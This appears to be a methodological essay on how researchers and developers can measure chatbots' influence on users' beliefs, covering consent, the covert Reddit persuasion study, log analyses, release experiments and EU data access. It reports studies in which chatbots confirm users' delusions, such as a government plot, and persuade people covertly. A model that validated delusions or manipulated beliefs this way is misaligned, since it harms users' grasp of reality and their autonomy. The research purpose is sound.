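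Researchers can measure how informed consent affects the result by randomising an additional warning, as in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. One of its experiments also included a group that was told what that particular AI was trying to achieve. In a live experiment, everyone could give the same informed consent, and a random half could get a reminder later. If the reminder made little difference, the original consent probably had little effect on the result too.

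Demand effects, in which people give the answers they think the researchers want, are a separate problem. People who take $80 to give up AI can easily guess that the study is about AI's harms, and that experiment used a one-day control group partly to reduce the effect of such guesses. In the stealth experiment, participants who had one openly persuasive conversation rated their chatbot 1.55 sd higher on trying to persuade them than the control group, which talked about an unrelated topic. Some of the 0.36 sd change in their attitudes may therefore have been politeness. The stealth group rated its chatbot only 0.13 sd higher than the control group did, so few of its members are likely to have worked out what the researchers wanted.

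Researchers can make guessing harder by asking about many subjects in the same survey. They can also send the last survey months later, when people have less reason to connect it with the chatbot, or record something people do, such as whether they sign a petition.

Late surveys conflict with immediate debriefing, in which researchers tell participants what the study did and why. Immediate debriefing may undo the effect the survey is meant to measure, but delaying it leaves people misled for months. The conflict is much milder if the study uses only accurate information, or makes the chatbot more balanced instead of less. If a study exposes people to false claims, the researchers should correct those claims at once and give up the late survey.

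Akbulut and colleagues debriefed all participants, including dropouts, told them which chatbot version they had used, and let them have their data deleted. Lam and colleagues let participants inspect everything the extension had collected and remove what they did not want to share. About a quarter removed something, usually only a few adverts. Chatbot users would probably remove more, and their conversations may also describe relatives or colleagues who never agreed to take part. Replay experiments and matched puppets raise particular concern because they send people's questions to a chatbot company again.

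Live experiments also need safeguards while they run. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, and they changed its instructions before the main study. Velez and colleagues set up instant alerts for unsafe exchanges. In their social media test, they told the chatbot to stop arguing its case if a user showed signs of distress.

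Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on Reddit users without their knowledge or consent. They posted well over a thousand AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers first used an AI model to infer the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. They told the moderators only after they had collected the data. Members protested, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

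The researchers argued that people had to be unaware of the experiment for it to be realistic, and that the public needs to know how well AI can persuade. The experiments with warnings show that awareness does change how people respond. But the benefit to the public does not give researchers the right to impose risks on people who had no chance to refuse. Some members may have discussed painful experiences with someone they believed had been through the same thing. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules.

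The realistic setting also did not produce a good measure of belief. The main outcome was whether someone awarded a "delta", the forum's public mark for a comment that changed their view. The study had no private survey before or after, and no follow-up on whether the change lasted. A comment that claims to come from a rape victim may persuade people because of who they think wrote it, so the result is hard to apply to a chatbot that people know is an AI.

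Deceiving people is different from deceiving a platform's software. Sock puppets on X or TikTok can pose as ordinary users without talking to anyone. Morosini and colleagues let their AI accounts like posts and follow authors but not write anything, to limit their effect on other people.

Researchers could have studied the same question in other ways. The forum's moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its members. Velez and colleagues tested covert persuasion during everyday use, with people who had agreed to take part.

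## Evidence that needs the chatbot's developer

Outside researchers can recruit volunteers and alter the chatbots those volunteers use, but only a chatbot's developer can see every user's conversations and decide which version each user gets.

Volunteers can supply some of the missing conversations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 Americans, whom a data company had paid to share them. The histories contained more than 1.1 million prompts, divided by topic into about 395,000 conversations. Despite the amount of text, if a problem affects one user in 1,000, a sample of this many people would include only two or three of them.

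Outsiders also can't be sure which version of a model a user received. A developer may give a new version to some users before others, or change a model without changing its name. Suppose researchers compare users' beliefs before and after an announced release date, but 30% of users had the new version early and 20% still have the old one afterwards. The share on the new version rises only from 30% to 80%, so the comparison captures about half of the version's effect. The developer's records would show who had which version, including any group it had deliberately left on the old one, which outsiders may not know exists.

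### What developers have found in their logs

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team had AI models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

A conversation had "disempowerment potential" if it could distort the user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgements with the chatbot's, or hand personal decisions over to the chatbot. The most common severe form was a potential distortion of reality, such as Claude confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. It appeared in about one in 1,300 of the conversations studied (0.076%). About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, these rates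 would mean about 76,000 of the first kind and 300,000 of the second.

The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. Outside auditors don't have such figures for how people use a chatbot.

The study came closest to measuring belief when its classifier looked for signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, which it found in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%). Some of these users thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. But the logs contain no comparison group. Users often came looking for confirmation of something they already suspected, and without Claude they might have kept the suspicion or found support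 for it elsewhere.

Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably a lower bound, because people can act on bad advice and never mention it to the chatbot. But classification errors could make the figures too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, it would report a rate of 0.05% even if there were no real cases. The main accuracy measure is too loose to rule this out. More than 95% of the classifier's severity ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

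OpenAI combined its logs with a survey in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). It ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to find emotional content, such as affection, pet names or requests for support. The study concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of the mode's users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The pop-up survey drew 4,076 replies.

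The researchers looked more closely at about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. Most of them rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few did so in more than half of their conversations. Users who called ChatGPT a friend in the survey had more emotional conversations. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether changes in a user's conversations came from the model or from events in the user's life.

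### A trial that disagreed with the logs

In OpenAI's logs, most kinds of emotional content were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. This difference does not establish that talking aloud makes people more emotional with a chatbot. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested that claim in a randomised trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*.

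The researchers gave participants special ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the accounts for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's own choice). Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished.

When the researchers assigned the mode, they found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. ChatGPT's own messages triggered the classifiers more often in text than in either voice. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional contact choose voice, which would explain the pattern in the logs. A larger log study would have had the same problem, because users would still have chosen the mode themselves.

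The trial's results on well-being are harder to interpret. After adjusting for daily use, Fang and colleagues found that people assigned to a voice ended up slightly less lonely than those assigned to text, by an estimated 0.04 points for the neutral voice and 0.03 for the engaging one on a scale from 1 to 4. But the assignment also changed daily use, which averaged 4.35 minutes with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener than the average text user, while someone who talked to the engaging voice for six minutes was typical of that group. Adjusting for time treats these two people as alike, which loses some of the protection that randomisation provides. To find the effect of giving someone a voice chatbot, the researchers would need to compare the groups without that adjustment.

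Heavier users were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomise how long people used the chatbot. People who socialised less before the trial also tended to use the chatbot slightly more during it. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the small overall fall in loneliness could have come from the season or the holidays.

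The trial didn't ask about political or factual beliefs, but a developer could add such questions to the same design. Phang and colleagues write that users should know about and opt in to experiments on their emotional well-being, so the developer would have to recruit people openly rather than quietly change the chatbot for ordinary users and watch what happens.

### Turning a release into an experiment

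A developer has its best chance to measure influence when it releases a new version. If it randomly chooses which users get the version first, it can compare them with similar users who don't have it yet.

Some weeks before the release, the company would invite a random sample of users to a study with occasional surveys. Those who agreed would answer questions about their beliefs several times. The company would then randomly move some of them to the new version and keep the rest on the old one for, say, six months, while the surveys continued. People would have to agree before the assignment, because otherwise the version they received could affect who joined. For these users, the estimand is

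E[Bᵢ(new version) − Bᵢ(old version)]

A staggered release is easier for a company to accept. The company might divide users at random into eight groups and move one group to the new version each week. In the fourth week, researchers could compare the groups that had switched with those still waiting. A political scandal that week would affect both, so it would not distort the comparison. But after eight weeks nobody would remain on the old version, so measuring effects over months still requires a group that keeps the old version for longer.

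The developer's great advantage is its number of users. By the formula for two equal groups, detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations requires 15.7 / 0.02², or about 39,000 people per group. If only 1% of invited users joined and finished, the developer would need to invite nearly 8 million to fill both groups. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025.

To study rare groups, the developer could also use conversations from before the release to identify people who often discuss politics or seem to be in distress, and invite more of them to take part. It could then measure how the new version affected the people with the most exposure, which multiplying average exposure by average response does not show. However, if the developer knew that the new version was safer for people with delusions, it could not justify leaving them on the old one.

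A null result would not show that the chatbot has no influence, because the experiment compares it with the older version rather than with no chatbot. If both versions slanted their answers on immigration in the same way, both could influence users a great deal and the experiment would still find no difference. To test for this, the company could add a third group that uses a deliberately balanced chatbot.

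The planned analysis should be on a public register before the release, including its outcomes, subgroups and exclusions. If a company asked about 20 unrelated beliefs and the new version affected none of them, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Without that record, the company could publish only that result, or only the rest as proof that its chatbot has no influence. Outside statisticians should hold the list of who received which version, analyse the data themselves, and be free to publish without the company's approval. OpenAI and MIT registered their main questions in advance, but OpenAI employees co-wrote both papers.

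### Sudden updates as natural experiments

Developers often replace a model for everyone at once. Researchers can treat the update as a natural experiment, an event they did not control that substitutes for random assignment. If they are surveying users at the time, they can look for a sudden change in beliefs after the update.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It is hard to draw a conclusion from that timing alone.

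The new models may have contributed, but there are other explanations. Conversations on high-risk subjects became more common, although the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Better models may also have made fewer simple mistakes for users to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of rated conversations. The rise took several months, whereas a new model changes the replies at once. The researchers therefore did not attribute the rise to any one cause. They had far more data than any outsider, but no randomly chosen group of users had stayed on the earlier models.

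Users also gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, so these ratings would have been a poor way to detect either problem.

Adding people who don't use the chatbot makes a natural experiment stronger. The estimate is then

(users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

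Suppose that after a chatbot update, belief in a false claim falls from 30% to 27% among users and from 31% to 30% among non-users (invented figures). The estimated effect of the update is −3 − (−1) = −2 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if belief would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the update. If users also read more news, a widely reported correction of the claim could produce the same result.

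Other changes to the product can coincide with a model update. A company may introduce a memory feature, raise the limit on free messages or redesign the app on the same day. For example, OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT across 31 markets on 24 August 2026, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. Researchers studying a model update that month could have mistaken the effect of the adverts for that of the model. Only people on the free and low-cost plans see the adverts, so if the update reached every plan, researchers could check whether beliefs also changed among people on the more expensive plans. Publicity may also bring in new users, so researchers need to follow the same people rather than survey whoever is using the chatbot that week.

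Natural experiments suit fast effects better than slow ones. In the week after an update, little else may have changed, but users may have had only one or two relevant conversations. After six months they may have had many, but by then the company has probably updated the model again.

### Data access under European law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a legal route to data held by very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) describes it as the first AI chatbot to come under the Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (European Commission,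 2026). So in early December 2026, researchers could not yet use Article 40 to obtain ChatGPT data. Anthropic's Claude was not among the services designated on 31 August.

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that helps to supervise ChatGPT, describes two routes to data in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Under Article 40(12), researchers can apply directly to a company for data that is already public. This helps them study Reddit posts, but not people's conversations with ChatGPT, which are private.

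Under Article 40(4), researchers can request non-public data, but a national regulator has to vet them first. They must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*. They must also show that they need the data they request. The detailed procedure took effect on 29 October 2025.

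Vetted researchers may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU and how companies reduce them. These risks include harm to elections and to mental well-being, so a study of political influence on European users could qualify, but a study of American voters would not.

It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the law covers. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that the law will cover the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that whether it will cover the chat function is undecided. The paper argues that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators reject this argument, researchers might get data on answers about polling stations but not on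 long conversations about a user's fears. They would then have little access to the emotional conversations in the developers' own studies.

Article 40(4), as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, requires companies to "provide access to data", but even full access would not let researchers run experiments. They might ask for the results of a test that OpenAI had already run, but the article does not let them make OpenAI keep a random group of users on an old model. The Act also requires yearly independent audits, though Olaizola Rosenblat points out that companies choose their own auditors.

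Another provision, Article 38, could help indirectly. It requires very large services to offer at least one recommender option that does not use profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that ChatGPT's memory across conversations should count as profiling, and that letting users switch it off might satisfy the rule. Researchers could then randomly encourage consenting users to switch memory off and compare their beliefs with those of people who kept it on. Even with memory off, the chatbot would still adapt to what users revealed within a conversation.

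### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders now work inside AI companies by agreement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

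This kind of access would be enough to check a release experiment from the inside, but the evaluators have mainly used it for other purposes. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not what users came to believe. Each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope, so it can study influence on users only if its agreement allows it.

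Redaction could matter a great deal in such a study. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in the November assessment, because it thought publishing that evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers then have to trust METR's judgement. For a study of beliefs, the companies and evaluators could agree in advance to always publish the group averages, sample sizes and dropout rates, since none of these reveals how to build a model.

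### Fake accounts and the law

Researchers can keep using sock puppets to avoid depending on a company, but their legal position is less secure than some audits suggest. Morosini and colleagues write that a 2018 court decision allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms of service for research, citing *Sandvig v. Barr*. The opinion they cite is from March 2020, and the ruling was narrower than they describe.

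The case takes its name from Christian Sandvig, who had helped define the sock-puppet audit. Researchers wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. They feared being charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and argued that prosecuting them would violate their right to free speech. A federal district court in Washington ruled that breaking a public website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the part of the law at issue. The judge therefore dismissed the case as moot and did not decide the free-speech question.

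The court therefore did not establish a right to open fake accounts. Its decision does not bind other courts, leaves websites free to close such accounts or sue for breach of contract, and does not protect researchers who break through a password or other technical barrier. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read the anti-hacking law narrowly, but it left open whether limits found only in a contract or policy can ever count under that law. Other countries have their own laws. Morosini and colleagues also worked with a law clinic, which is a better precaution than relying on one ruling.

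### What cooperation costs

Morosini and colleagues consider experiments run by platforms the strongest way to identify cause, but note that they are rare and happen only when a platform chooses to run them. That choice can bias the evidence even if every experiment is honest. A company might agree to test an update that it expects to look harmless and refuse to test a feature that worries its staff. Registration does not remove this bias, because it exposes hidden results only from experiments that a company has started.

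Whether involving the developer is worth the loss of independence depends on the claim. Outsiders can show without help that a chatbot gives worse answers in Spanish or fails to protect a teenager, and a company's involvement would only make the finding less credible. But they can rarely test whether an update slightly changed the beliefs of millions of people, because they can rarely recruit enough users or find out who received which version. For that kind of claim, an experiment with the developer is worth some loss of independence, provided that outsiders control the assignment list and the analysis.

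Outsiders can also check part of the company's work. Some participants in a release experiment could donate their chat histories directly to an independent team, which could compare them with the company's records. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI published the instructions for their classifiers, so the team could apply the same definitions to the donated conversations. Before the release, the team could also run sock puppets on the current version through the public website and, if the company allowed it, on the new version. If the two versions gave nearly identical answers on a subject, the experiment would be unlikely to find a difference in beliefs about it, and the team could say so before anyone saw the results.
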